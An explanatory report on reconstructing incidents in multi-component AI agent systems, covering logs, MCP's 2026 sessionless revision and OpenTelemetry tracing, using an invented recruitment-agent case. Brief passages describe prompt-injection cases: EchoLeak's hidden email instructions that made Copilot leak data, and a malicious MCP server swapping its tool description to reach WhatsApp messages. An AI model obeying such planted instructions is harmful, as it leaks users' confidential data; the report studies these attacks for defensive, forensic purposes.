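# Where evidence lives in modular agent systems and who can reconstruct an incident

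## What an agent system is made of and what an investigator needs to know

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model selects actions and other programs carry them out. A user gives the system a goal, such as filling a vacancy, and the system works towards it over many steps, looking up data in one place and changing it in another. When a step does harm, somebody has to reconstruct the incident, which means establishing what happened, in what order, through which component and on whose authority. Most agents consist of several programs with different owners, and each owner holds only the records its own program keeps.

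### The parts and who runs them

The central program is the host, the application that a person opens or a business installs. The host assembles the text for the model, sends it, and makes any tool calls in the model's reply. Researchers often call this code the scaffold or scaffolding. The model usually runs on the computers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which ties every call to the model to a customer's account.

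A tool server is a separate program that offers the agent actions or data. Either the host's owner or an outside firm may run it. It connects the agent to the system that does the work, such as a database or a mail system. Some organisations also route calls between the host and the tool servers through a gateway, which can check and record each call.

Many hosts reach their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which the full conversation history stays with the host. Each tool server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into the other servers. This protects users' data but means that the operator of a single tool server can rarely reconstruct an incident alone.

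*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP. Only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models, and most of the other agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. For example, a business can build an agent on HubSpot's Breeze platform, which calls OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues concluded that neither the platform nor the business fully controls or fully sees what the other contributes.

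Agents also differ in how much of their work users can see. Ten of the 30 agents gave a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning, six showed only summarised reasoning, and twelve had either no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had reached a limit. These counts come from public documentation, so a company may well log more internally than its customers can see.

### A recruitment agent that rejects 40 applicants

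In an invented example, an employer uses a recruitment agent to screen 120 applicants for electrician jobs. The employer licenses the host application from a software firm and runs it on its own servers, with a gateway in front of the tools. A model company owns the model. The host can reach three tool servers: one for the employer's applicant database, one for a mail service, and one that an outside background-check vendor operates.

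On Monday morning a recruiter types an instruction to check every applicant's certificate and notify those who do not qualify. The host fetches the list of applicants through the database server and then, at the model's request, calls the vendor's server to run 120 certificate checks. The server returns a check number as a handle, an identifier that the model must pass back in a later call to collect the results.

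The results mark 40 certificates as invalid, all from one training college. The vendor's database lists the college's accreditation as withdrawn, but the entry is wrong because a clerk at the vendor confused the college with another of a similar name. The agent marks the 40 applicants as rejected in the employer's database and sends each of them a rejection letter through the mail service. Nobody reviews the letters because an administrator at the employer switched off approval for outgoing mail some months earlier.

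On Wednesday the vendor notices its mistake and corrects the entry. On Thursday the first applicant complains. If the employer's investigator repeats the check, the certificate comes back as valid, and several explanations fit the facts. The vendor may have returned a false result on Monday. The host may have cut off a long result before passing it on, or the model may have treated "pending" as "invalid". The recruiter's instruction may also have been wrong.

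The table lists who operates each part and what that part would plausibly log in an ordinary installation. Operators can change most of these defaults.

| Part | Operator | What it would log by default |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Employer, using the software firm's application | The recruiter's instruction, the model's replies, each tool call and the result |
| Model | Model company | Text in and out of each call, with time, session identifier and account, for a limited period |
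| Gateway | Employer | Time, calling program and tool name; arguments and results only if the employer turns this on |
| Database tool server | Employer | Errors and start-up messages |
| Applicant database | Employer | Each applicant's current status, the time of the last change and the account that made it |
| Mail tool server | Mail company | Time and outcome of each request, with the employer's account |
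| Mail system | Mail company | Sender, recipient, time and delivery result |
| Background-check tool server | Vendor | Employer's account, check number and time |
| Vendor's database of colleges | Vendor | The current entry for each college, with no history |

The model company's row is based on the log that *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes such a firm keeps. The rows for the tool servers are more of a guess. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) advises teams that run tool servers to send their logs to the program's error output or to a tracing system, but each team decides how much those logs contain.

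### Logs, traces and transcripts

A log is a series of timestamped messages that a program writes as it runs. OpenTelemetry is a widely used set of tools for recording what software does. Its *Observability primer* warns that log messages usually lack context, such as where a call came from, and need not belong to any particular user's request. A trace supplies that context by linking the records of one piece of work across several programs. It is made up of timed steps called spans. In the recruitment case, a single trace could run from the recruiter's instruction through the host and the vendor's tool server to the lookup in the vendor's database, provided that every program on the way took part in the tracing.

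A transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. It normally comes from the host and covers only what passed through the host.

An investigator who combines records from different programs needs a way to match them. OpenTelemetry describes matching by time as the most basic method and matching by shared trace and span identifiers as another. Any value that appears in two records and ties them to the same event can serve as a correlation identifier. The vendor's check number is one, because it appears in both the host's transcript and the vendor's log. Request numbers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are less reliable. Each response must repeat the number of its request, but a sender may reuse that number once the request has been answered, so the same number can appear many times in a week of logs.

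Logs, traces and transcripts are all records of what has happened in a system, while state is the information the system needs to continue. The distinction matters because MCP has been a stateless protocol since its July 2026 revision, which removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. In Kearns's example, one call creates a shopping basket and returns its number, and every later call passes that number back. The protocol keeps nothing between calls, but the shop's application still has to store the basket.

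Neither fact determines whether anyone can later find out what was in the basket at five past ten. A server that keeps no state between requests can still log every request and keep the log for years. The vendor's database of colleges does keep state, but after Wednesday's correction it has no record of what it contained on Monday.

### What a reconstruction has to establish

**What text did the model receive?** The host is the best source, because it assembled the text. The model company received the same text and may have added instructions of its own. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in agent testing, too, the inputs are spread over the test, the scaffold and the model company, and that piecing together exactly what the agent received can be hard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026)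 ranks the evidence in AI systems by how fast it decays and puts this text second, after the working memory of the processors that run the model. Unless somebody logs the text, it is usually lost when the request ends. In the case of the 40 rejections, finding the word "invalid" in the text would show that the model did not invent it.

**What action did the model's reply specify?** The host and the model company both hold the reply. It may include written reasoning that can point to a false assumption, but this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

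**What did the tools execute?** A request in a transcript does not prove that anything happened, because the host can block a call and a tool server can fail halfway. The tool server has evidence of what ran, and the system behind it has stronger evidence. The mail system's log, for example, establishes that 40 letters went out.

Even a complete transcript describes actions at the level of the agent's functions and leaves out the code that ran. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) examines an incident in GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports. The analyst had the user's account, the finished report, the agent's log and the source code. The log recorded the task, the research plan, the links and the calls to the model. The analyst still had to trace data through the source code and faced 1,518 candidates, which would have taken hours to inspect by hand.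 Lower-level records, by contrast, leave out what an action meant. A recorded click on one region of a web page is of little use until somebody works out that the region was the "approve" button.

**What came back?** The tool server sent the result and the host received it, so each could keep a copy, and a difference between the copies would reveal a fault in transit. In the recruitment case, the only copy is in the employer's transcript. The vendor logs the check number but not the result, so it can't confirm or refute what the transcript shows. The host may also shorten or reformat a result before passing it to the model, so an investigator also needs to know what the model received.

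**In what order did it happen?** The transcript gives the sequence of calls and results as the host handled them. To place events outside the host in order, the investigator depends on other computers' clocks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists delays and inconsistent clocks among the technical obstacles to reporting agent incidents. A disagreement of a few seconds would not matter for an entry that the vendor corrected two days later, but it would if the correction had come while the agent was collecting its results.

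**On whose authority did the agent act?** The host holds the recruiter's instruction and, if it keeps a history of its settings, the administrator's decision to switch off approvals. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to show whether an agent acted with a user's permissions or under its own identity, and which identity it used for each tool call. Kearns notes that a shared tool server uses its own credentials when it acts for many callers. The applicant database would therefore show the tool server's account as the author of all 40 rejections. MCP lets the calling program give its name but does not verify it.

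Conventional audit rules cover part of this. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page reproduces a control from NIST, the US standards institute, that requires audit records to establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. A log that met this standard would do much to show what ran, in what order and on whose authority. But AU-3 does not list the full text that a program received, and without that text an investigator cannot tell whether the program received a bad input or responded badly to a good one.

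No party in the recruitment case can answer all six questions from its own records. Chocron and colleagues note that the model company sees the calls and the account behind them but not the agent's tools or its outside actions, while the people who receive those actions don't see the calls. A rejected applicant has only a letter. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the most durable evidence, such as the model's weights and training data, usually stays with its developer, where the party that first suffers the harm can't reach it. The employer is better placed than most to answer the questions, but only while its host's transcript survives.

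### What firms should keep and what they should share

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would tell them apart. They distinguish system factors (training, standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors. A cognitive error is an observable flaw in how an agent handles its inputs, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. The same 40 letters could result from a contextual factor (the vendor's wrong entry), a system factor (a host that cut off the result) or a cognitive error (a model output that treated "pending" as "invalid").

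An agent may contain several models, along with filters and code that reformats text. If each component logs its own inputs and outputs, an investigator can find where a correct result became incorrect. A single transcript taken at the end of the chain would not show whether the host cut a result short or received it that way.

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should retain for investigators who ask.

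| Information | In the incident report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and all other components, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and design documents, a change log for each version, and secure access to the system in serious cases |
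| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements, data collected about users | Calls made or attempted, data returned, errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Their test case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. They could identify plausible factors of all three kinds from the public advisories, but they could not determine why the model followed the instructions. They would have needed the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences.

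Deciding how long to keep such material is harder. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited initial storage period, provided it is extended when an investigation needs more time and is longer for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Under a 30-day rule, if an applicant complained after five weeks, the model company would already have deleted its copy.

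The proposals address developers and deployers, and they call for a tool's internal details only where those firms can obtain them. This leaves a gap in the recruitment case, where the most important piece of evidence is the background-check vendor's overwritten entry, and the vendor is neither a developer nor a deployer. The proposals also depend on voluntary adoption, except where a law requires logging.

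Drawing on 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues extend the list for security incidents. They add every read and write to an agent's memory, the messages between agents, and the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. For tools, they add the exact calls, arguments and responses, and the authentication tokens. They also warn that an attacker could provoke an incident at a rival to force confidential material into a report, and they do not settle how much of the logged evidence a firm should disclose. Removing names may not be enough to protect personal data, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised data. The employer's transcript contains the details of all 120 applicants, so an outside investigator who receives the whole transcript also receives the data of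 the 80 whom the error did not affect.

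## The 2026 Model Context Protocol: tool servers without sessions

The operator of a tool server can log only what reaches the server, and for many agents the Model Context Protocol (MCP) determines what the server receives. On 28 July 2026 the protocol's maintainers released a version without sessions. Under the previous version, dated 25 November 2025, a server could give each session an identifier, and an operator who logged it could later identify the requests from the same session.

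Losing that identifier matters little to an investigator who has the host's transcript. It matters more to an operator who has only the tool server's log, because a way to group the log's entries by conversation must now be set up in advance.

### A tool call before and after the change

Under the November 2025 version, a host had to start with a handshake. It sent the tool server its name, the protocol version and the optional features it supported. The server replied with the same details about itself, and the host confirmed that it was ready.

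The Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) let a server add a session identifier to its reply. A host that received an identifier had to repeat it in every later request, in a header (a short labelled field that precedes the body of a web request). A session consisted of related interactions between one server and one client, the part of the host that talks to a tool server. The server could end the session at any time.

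Busy tool servers run as several identical copies, called instances, and a load balancer spreads requests among them. Sessions made this awkward because the instance that carried out the handshake held the session's state. Operators had to route all of a host's requests to that instance, and often had to maintain a shared session store.

A post on the release candidate by the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers compares the protocol's old and new versions using a search for "otters". In the old version, the host performs the handshake, receives an identifier and includes it when calling the search tool. In the new version, the host sends a single request containing the protocol version, the tool's name and the search term, and any server instance can answer.

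The change mainly affects tool servers that hosts reach over a network. A host can also start a tool server as a program on its own computer, and these servers never had a session identifier.

### Why the maintainers removed sessions

Changes to MCP begin as written enhancement proposals. In *Make MCP Stateless*, Hefner and Roth (2025) argued for dropping the handshake. An ordinary load balancer would send a host's second request to an instance that lacked the session's state. If an instance crashed, its sessions were lost and the hosts had to start again. Developers also had to write code to create, track and delete session state, which was a common source of bugs. Hefner and Roth considered making the handshake optional but rejected the idea because every host and server would have had to support two ways of working.

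Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, gave a reason more relevant to evidence: hosts had never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until shortly before the proposal. Most desktop applications kept one session open from launch until the user closed the program, while web applications typically opened one per page load. Almost none resumed an old session after a restart. A session identifier in a server's log could therefore refer to a single call or to a whole day of unrelated conversations, and the server's operator could not tell which.

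To estimate how much the removal would break, Alexander surveyed a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP server repositories. In 90% of them, the application never referred to the session identifier, and in another 6.3%, only standard connection code did. The rest stored application data under the identifier (2.5%), used it to route requests through a gateway or proxy (0.7%), or tied login data to it (0.5%).

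These figures show that few applications needed sessions to work. They are less informative about logs, because the language model that classified the repositories had no category for servers that used the session identifier only to sort records. Alexander acknowledges that some servers used it this way, but argues that the sorting was already inconsistent because hosts opened sessions so differently.

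According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, one large operator, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, first ran its tool server without sessions. The server worked well, but the team could not track which clients were making which calls, so it began issuing session identifiers for its usage statistics.

### Identifiers, names and handles

The session identifier also helped identify individual requests. Under the old rules, a host could not use the same request number twice within a session, so the session identifier and request number together identified exactly one request. Now only the number is left, and a host may reuse it. The official TypeScript and Python toolkits count upwards, but each client keeps its own count, so two clients can easily reach number 18 in the same minute.

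The handshake also used to carry the host's name, once per session. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the official list of differences between the versions, now recommends that hosts include their name in every request and that servers include theirs in every result. Hefner and Roth's proposal required the host's name, but the final version does not. Where hosts follow the recommendation, a log line can identify the calling program without reference to an earlier handshake. But the name identifies only the software, so two recruiters who use the same application would appear under the same name.

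The protocol treats a handle, such as the basket number in the shopping example, as ordinary text, both in the result that issues it and in the arguments of later calls. Handles therefore appear in the host's transcript and are saved whenever the host saves its conversations. Session identifiers, by contrast, travelled in headers that the model never received.

Handles also group requests by object rather than by conversation. Alexander describes an agent that creates one shopping basket and gives its number to several subagents, which each add goods to the basket. A log of basket numbers would group all of their calls, even if each subagent had its own connection. It would also combine two unrelated conversations that used the same basket, so an investigator may need something else to tell which conversation a call came from.

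Handles have two weaknesses as evidence. First, nothing in a message marks a value as a handle, so an investigator has to work that out from the tool's documentation or the field's name. Alexander left a formal marker for a later proposal. Second, if a tool server doesn't check who is calling, anyone with a valid handle can use it, so a log containing current handles is itself a security risk. Alexander recommends that such servers use random, unguessable handles with a limited lifetime.

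### One action that appears as two requests

Some tools need an answer from the user before they act. Under the November 2025 version, the server could send the host a question while the original call stayed open. Under the new version, the server ends the first request by returning the question. The host collects the answer, then repeats the call with the answer attached.

In the maintainers' example, a tool returns the question "Delete 3 files?" with a string called `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to resume the work. The host must send this string back unchanged. Any server instance can then complete the deletion, even one that did not handle the first request.

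Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, points out that one approved action will normally appear as two requests in a server's access log. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires the two requests to have different numbers. Körbächer advises operators to add a correlation identifier or a trace so that they can match the two without logging `requestState`, which an intruder might be able to use to resume a privileged operation. The new version of the protocol also removed an identifier for approvals that the user completed outside the host, for example on a separate web page. A server that needs one has to put its own inside `requestState`.

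An unmatched first request is hard to interpret because the host is not required to return with an answer. The user may have refused or closed the application, or the host may have crashed. One click could also lead to two completed actions in the server's log unless the server enforces single use of `requestState`. Servers can limit reuse by giving `requestState` a short life and tying it to one user and one request, but these measures do not guarantee that it works only once.

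If an operator logs full requests, the log of the second request contains both the tool's arguments and the user's answer. To establish what the user agreed to, an investigator also needs the server's first reply, which contains the wording of the question. Approvals are now easier to trace because a server may question the user only while it is processing a request from the host, so every question has a call that led to it. Earlier versions only recommended this restriction.

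Broken connections can also double the number of log lines. A server can send its reply to a slow request as a stream of messages. The November 2025 version let servers make these streams resumable, so a host could reconnect and collect the rest of a reply. Under that version, servers were also not supposed to treat a lost connection as a cancellation.

The new version reverses both rules. Under *Streamable HTTP*, the server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. The host must then resend the request as a new request with a new number. If the server had already finished the work when the connection broke, the action may happen twice.

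The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) had already noted that the previous version of MCP does not itself make it safe to repeat an operation. For long jobs, Hefner and Roth direct developers to an optional feature called tasks, in which the server issues a handle that the host can use to fetch the result after an interruption. This avoids repeating the job and leaves the same handle in both the host's and the server's records.

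### Tool descriptions that come from a cache

Before a model can use a tool, the host requests a list of tools and their descriptions from the tool server and adds it to the model's input. A description can change what an agent does. The NSA guide gives an example in which researchers connected a malicious tool server to a host that also had access to a user's WhatsApp messages. The server supplied a harmless description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. To investigate such a case, an investigator needs the exact description that the model received.

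Under the old version, a host could not safely assume that a list from one session was valid in the next, so it had to fetch the list again every session. This was wasteful, but each fetch left a line in the server's log. Now the server attaches a lifetime to the list, and the host can reuse its copy until it expires. If the server also marks the list as public, the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a shared gateway to store it and pass it on to any user. The tool server may then have no record of sending the list to a given host.

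Suppose the mail server in the recruitment example sets a five-minute lifetime for its tool list, and the host assembles the text for the model at 10:05. The host may have received the list at any time since 10:00, and the server may have changed the description since then, because the lifetime is only an estimate. If the mail company keeps dated copies of its descriptions, it can narrow the possibilities to the versions it served during those five minutes. However, the host may have received the list before 10:00, since a host may keep using an expired copy if it fails to get a new one.

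*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind this change, notes that a misconfigured or malicious server could set an excessive lifetime. It judges the security risk minimal because hosts can ignore the lifetime and fetch the list again. A long lifetime also hampers investigators by widening the range of descriptions the model could have received.

It is unclear how often this will matter. The official Python toolkit sets the lifetime to zero and the list to private unless the operator chooses otherwise, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Previously, a server could change its list in the middle of a session, for example by revealing extra tools once the agent had connected to a database. In the new version, lists may still differ between users with different permissions and may change over time, but they can no longer depend on the connection or on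 earlier calls. A dated history of the server's descriptions is therefore a better guide to what a given host received than it used to be, but the only direct evidence is still the text that the host sent to the model.

### Log messages

MCP has a logging feature that lets a tool server send messages such as "Connection failed" to the host. The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) now forbids the server to send these messages unless the host has asked for them in the request being handled. The maintainers have also deprecated the feature. It will stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it.

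The restriction applies to messages the server sends to the host. Operators can still keep their own logs. The maintainers recommend using OpenTelemetry or, if the tool server runs on the host's computer, writing logs to the error output, which the host can capture.

Without the old feature, no other party holds a second copy of the server's messages. If an outside vendor deletes its log or withholds it, the employer may have nothing from the vendor except the results of its calls. But the old feature was never a reliable substitute for an audit log. Hosts could discard the messages, and the rules prohibited personal identifying information in them, so they could not have named the applicants in the recruitment case.

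### Forty letters over three instances

The recruitment example shows how these changes combine. The mail company runs its tool server on three instances, A, B and C. On Monday morning the agent sends the 40 rejection letters. During the same few minutes, a second recruiter at the employer uses the same application to send 12 interview invitations for another job. Both batches go through the employer's single account with the mail company.

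The table covers five moments. It assumes that the host opens a separate connection for each recruiter's conversation and that, under the old version, the mail server issues session identifiers and makes its replies resumable. It also assumes that the mail company logs request numbers. Each log line also contains the time, the employer's account and the tool's name.

| What happened, as the host could record it | Mail server's log, November 2025 version | Mail server's log, July 2026 version |
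|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the 17th rejection letter | Instance A, session 4c1e, request 18 | Instance B, request 18 |
| The second recruiter sends an invitation | Instance B, session 9b07, request 18 | Instance C, request 18 |
| The agent sends the 18th rejection letter, and the connection breaks after the mail system has accepted it | Instance A, session 4c1e, request 19 | Instance A, request 19 |
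| The host tries to get the missing result | Instance A, session 4c1e, reply to request 19 resumed | Instance C, request 20 |
| The agent sends the 19th rejection letter | Instance A, session 4c1e, request 20 | Instance B, request 21 |

Under the old version, the mail company can search for session 4c1e and find all 40 rejection letters on instance A. The 12 invitations carry a different identifier. Under the new version, the company has to collect lines from all three instances, and a search for the employer's account returns 53 sending requests for 52 intended letters. Those lines don't show which requests were for rejections and which were for invitations. The request numbers form two rising sequences, which might help, but the sequences overlap and both contain an 18.

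The extra request is the second attempt at the 18th letter. The mail company can't tell from the tool server's log alone whether the agent meant to send two letters or the host repeated one request. The mail system's log records recipients, so it would show that one applicant received two messages seconds apart. The host's transcript should settle the question, because it would contain only one call from the model for that applicant.

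The old version gives this tidy result only under favourable assumptions. If the host had opened one session at start-up, both recruiters' letters would have carried the same identifier. A host that opened a new session for every call, as ChatGPT did, would have produced 52 identifiers, one for each letter. If the mail server had issued no identifiers, which the rules allowed, its operator would have had the same problem as under the new version.

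Approvals would add more lines. The employer's administrator had switched off approval in the host, but if the mail server itself asked for confirmation of every letter, the 40 rejections would produce at least 80 requests under the new version. The requests for a single letter could reach different instances.

The mail company can restore the grouping with a small change to its tools. It could add a tool that opens a mailing and returns a mailing number, and require that number in each call that sends a letter. If it logs the number, the 41 requests for rejection letters fall into one group wherever they were processed, and the second recruiter's invitations fall into another. The employer's transcript would also contain the number, so the two companies could match their records directly.

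### Whether the change fragments the audit trail

An audit trail is a record that lets somebody follow a series of actions from beginning to end. Removing sessions doesn't break the trail between different tool servers, because session identifiers never linked them. Each identifier covered one client and one server. The recruitment host could have had three unrelated identifiers, issued separately by the employer's database server, the mail company and the background-check vendor. Under either version of the protocol, an investigator needs the host's records to follow the agent from the certificate check to the rejection letter. The new version does document how to carry OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers in MCP messages, which can link the servers if all the parties take part.

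Logging was also often poor under the old version. In May 2026 the NSA reported that many MCP implementations kept no logs or recorded only minimal operating data, because the protocol left audit requirements to the people who built the software. It added that MCP did not define how to link a session to an identity. Even a complete list of the requests in session 4c1e might therefore not have shown which recruiter initiated them.

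Each request to a remote tool server must now include the type of operation in a header, and tool calls must include the tool's name in a second header. InfoQ (2026) notes that a gateway can therefore route and measure an agent's traffic without opening the request body. The gateway can also log this information. The employer's gateway sits in front of all three tool servers, so it can record the database lookups, certificate checks and letters in the order they passed through, and no session identifier could have provided that order.

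The headers include the tool's name but not its arguments, so 40 lines reading `send_mail` in the gateway's record would not show who received the letters. The Model Context Protocol transport rules partly address this by letting a tool server designate simple arguments, such as a mailing number, that hosts must copy into a header. The server must reject a request if the header and the body disagree. As long as the server carries out this check, the gateway's record is somewhat reliable, because a host can't complete a call to one tool while presenting it to the gateway as another.

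This change looks most like a loss when an operator has to work from its own log. Session identifiers were optional and inconsistent, but they took almost no effort to use. If the server issued one at the handshake, every host had to send it back, whatever the tools did. A developer has to design a tool around a handle, and many tools have no natural need for one because their actions, such as sending a letter, are complete in themselves. For operators who used the session identifier to sort their logs, Alexander suggests the authenticated account or a correlation identifier on each request. The account doesn't work in the recruitment example because both recruiters share it. A correlation identifier works, but MCP does not require anyone to supply one, and an operator who discovers the gap after an incident can't add identifiers to old log lines.

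The loss is therefore real but narrow, falling mainly on firms such as the mail company and the background-check vendor. It becomes serious if the host's transcript is missing or its owner refuses to share it, because a tool server's log may then be the best evidence of what the agent did. The NSA advises organisations to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and to add a cryptographic fingerprint of the result where feasible. A vendor could follow this advice under either version of the protocol, and its logs would be far more useful as evidence than a session identifier.

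Investigators will encounter both versions for some time. Under Alexander's proposal, servers that depend on sessions can stay on the old version until their developers adapt them, and hosts that support both versions use whichever one the server supports. A single run of the recruitment agent could involve a database server with sessions and a mail server without them. Requests under the new version must include the protocol version in a header. If the log records this value, an investigator can tell whether two similar requests could be the two halves of an approval.

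## OpenTelemetry: following one tool call across several servers

In distributed tracing, each program passes an identifier to the next, and a central store later uses it to join their records. If every program takes part, the mail company in the recruitment example can group the 40 rejection letters without a session identifier. But engineers developed tracing to find slow and faulty software, and some of its normal settings discard what an investigator needs.

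### How the identifier travels

Most tracing tools share a format called `traceparent`, which W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines. W3C is the organisation that publishes many of the web's technical standards. When the recruitment host asks the mail server to send a letter, it could attach this value:

`00-5d0c3f9a7be2418896c1e04fa27d63b8-8b27e51fc03d946a-01`

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
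| Version | `00` | Version of the format |
| Trace ID | `5d0c3f9a7be2418896c1e04fa27d63b8` | The whole piece of work; the same in every program |
| Parent ID | `8b27e51fc03d946a` | The caller's current span |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded its part (`00` means it did not) |

The program that receives the value starts a new span and stores the trace ID, a new span ID, and the caller's span ID as the parent. Before it calls another program, it puts its own span ID in the value's third field and keeps the trace ID unchanged. http.dev's *Traceparent* explains that repeating this at each step produces a tree of spans under a single trace ID.

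Each program sends its finished spans to a backend, a database with tools for searching and displaying traces, rather than to the next program in the chain. The spans may arrive in any order. The backend groups those with the same trace ID and attaches each to its parent, forming a tree whose root is the span without a parent.

These links partly solve the problem of inconsistent clocks. If the gateway's clock is three seconds behind, its span will seem to start before the host made the call, but the parent ID still shows that the call came first.

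Two companion values can travel with `traceparent`. The first, `tracestate`, holds entries from the tracing products that have handled the request, with the latest on the left. An investigator who finds it in a log learns which other products may hold part of the trace. The other, baggage, carries any labels the programs add. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a design proposal for agents on the Kubernetes platform, would use baggage to carry the ID of the user who delegated authority. The mail company could then identify the recruiter behind a request, which it cannot do from the employer's shared account.

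### One rejection letter as a tree

On the web, `traceparent` normally travels in a header. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) needs another place for it, because a tool server that the host starts on its own computer receives no web requests. In proposal SEP-414, the MCP maintainers documented the use of `_meta` for this, a part of each message reserved for additional information.

Names in `_meta` normally start with a prefix that shows who defined them. The maintainers exempted `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` because several toolkits already used the short names. If one toolkit wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and another looked for `traceparent`, the trace would break between them. For calls over the web, a gateway that reads only the headers will miss these values because they are inside the message. A related proposal, SEP-2028, deals with copying them into headers.

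For the 17th rejection letter, the relevant part of the tree could look like this. The right-hand column shows the first few characters of each span ID.

```
invoke_agent recruitment-agent         host               1f6a
├── chat                               host               4a90
├── tools/call send_mail (client)      host               8b27
│   └── forward request                gateway            c94d
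│       └── tools/call send_mail       mail tool server   37e8
│           └── deliver message        mail system        e05b
└── chat                               host               b16e
```

The first `chat` span covers the model call that produced the request to send the letter, and the second covers the call in which the host returned the result to the model. The host recorded both spans, and they contain nothing from inside the model company. This may change for some customers, as *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that exports traces from its platform to the customer's own tools.

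If the host starts one trace for each instruction, all 40 letters belong to the same trace. The mail company can search for that trace's ID and find the 41 requests for rejection letters, whichever instance handled them. The second recruiter's 12 invitations have a different trace ID. If the host made both attempts to send the 18th letter within one client span, the trace tree shows two server spans under a single call, which makes the extra request easier to explain.

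A program can also forward `traceparent` unchanged, as simple relays often do. If the gateway did this, it would leave no span, and the mail server's span would be a direct child of the host's. The tree would look complete even though the gateway was missing.

### What a span contains

An investigator can read spans from several programs together only if the programs describe their work in the same terms. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions list standard names for spans and their attributes, which are the labelled facts that a program attaches to a span.

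OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the record of every model call to include the type of operation, such as `chat`, and the model provider. The record must also include the requested model and the conversation identifier if they are available, and the type of error if the call failed. Most other details are only recommended. The *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name, identifier and version if the application supplies them.

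OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page lists the method, protocol version and session identifier for MCP calls, though the July 2026 protocol has no session identifier to record. The example MCP span in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* also includes the tool's name and the request number.

| Span | Typical attributes | Recorded only by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, model company, requested and actual model, response ID, reason for stopping, token counts | Messages to and from the model, standing instructions, tool descriptions |
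| Agent step | Agent name, ID and version, conversation ID | The same |
| MCP call | Method, tool name, request number, protocol version | Tool arguments and results |

An investigator can use the response ID to match a span to the model company's log, if that company issues the ID and stores it. The name of the model that answered can show the exact version, as when a program requests `gpt-4o` and receives an answer from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. The name of the model company is less reliable because the program records its best guess. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, and some pass them on to other companies' models.

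The number of spans may also differ from the number of requests. Holloran (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that one model-call span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries. The model company's log could therefore contain three requests for a single span in the trace.

The right-hand column matters most to an investigator. A default trace of the recruitment run would show that the agent requested the certificate results, called the model and sent 40 letters, with the time of each step. It would not show whether the vendor's result contained the word "invalid" or "pending", so the investigator would have no direct evidence of why the agent rejected anyone.

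OpenTelemetry also recommends against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be large. A host may take these descriptions from a cache. A trace that follows this default can therefore show that the model had just received a request when it called `send_mail`, but not how the mail server had described that tool.

An operator who wants the content can store it on the span. Greptime describes another method, which OpenTelemetry recommends for large volumes or sensitive data. The program saves the content in separate storage, which can have its own access rules and retention period, and puts only a link on the span. Even with capture on, the record may be incomplete, because the conventions allow tools to filter or shorten messages.

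### An unfinished standard

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI and MCP are still in development, although Business Tech Navigator reported in June 2026 that the OpenTelemetry group had released a stable specification in a new repository.

The repository does not support this. OpenTelemetry (2026) created it on 5 May, and by 22 May it had 123 open issues. A June copy of its front page lists no releases and gives "TODO" as the address of the machine-readable definitions. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* gives a more likely account of the June news, in which the project moved the definitions out of its core repository and left them all at the "Development" stage. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository was still labelled "Development".

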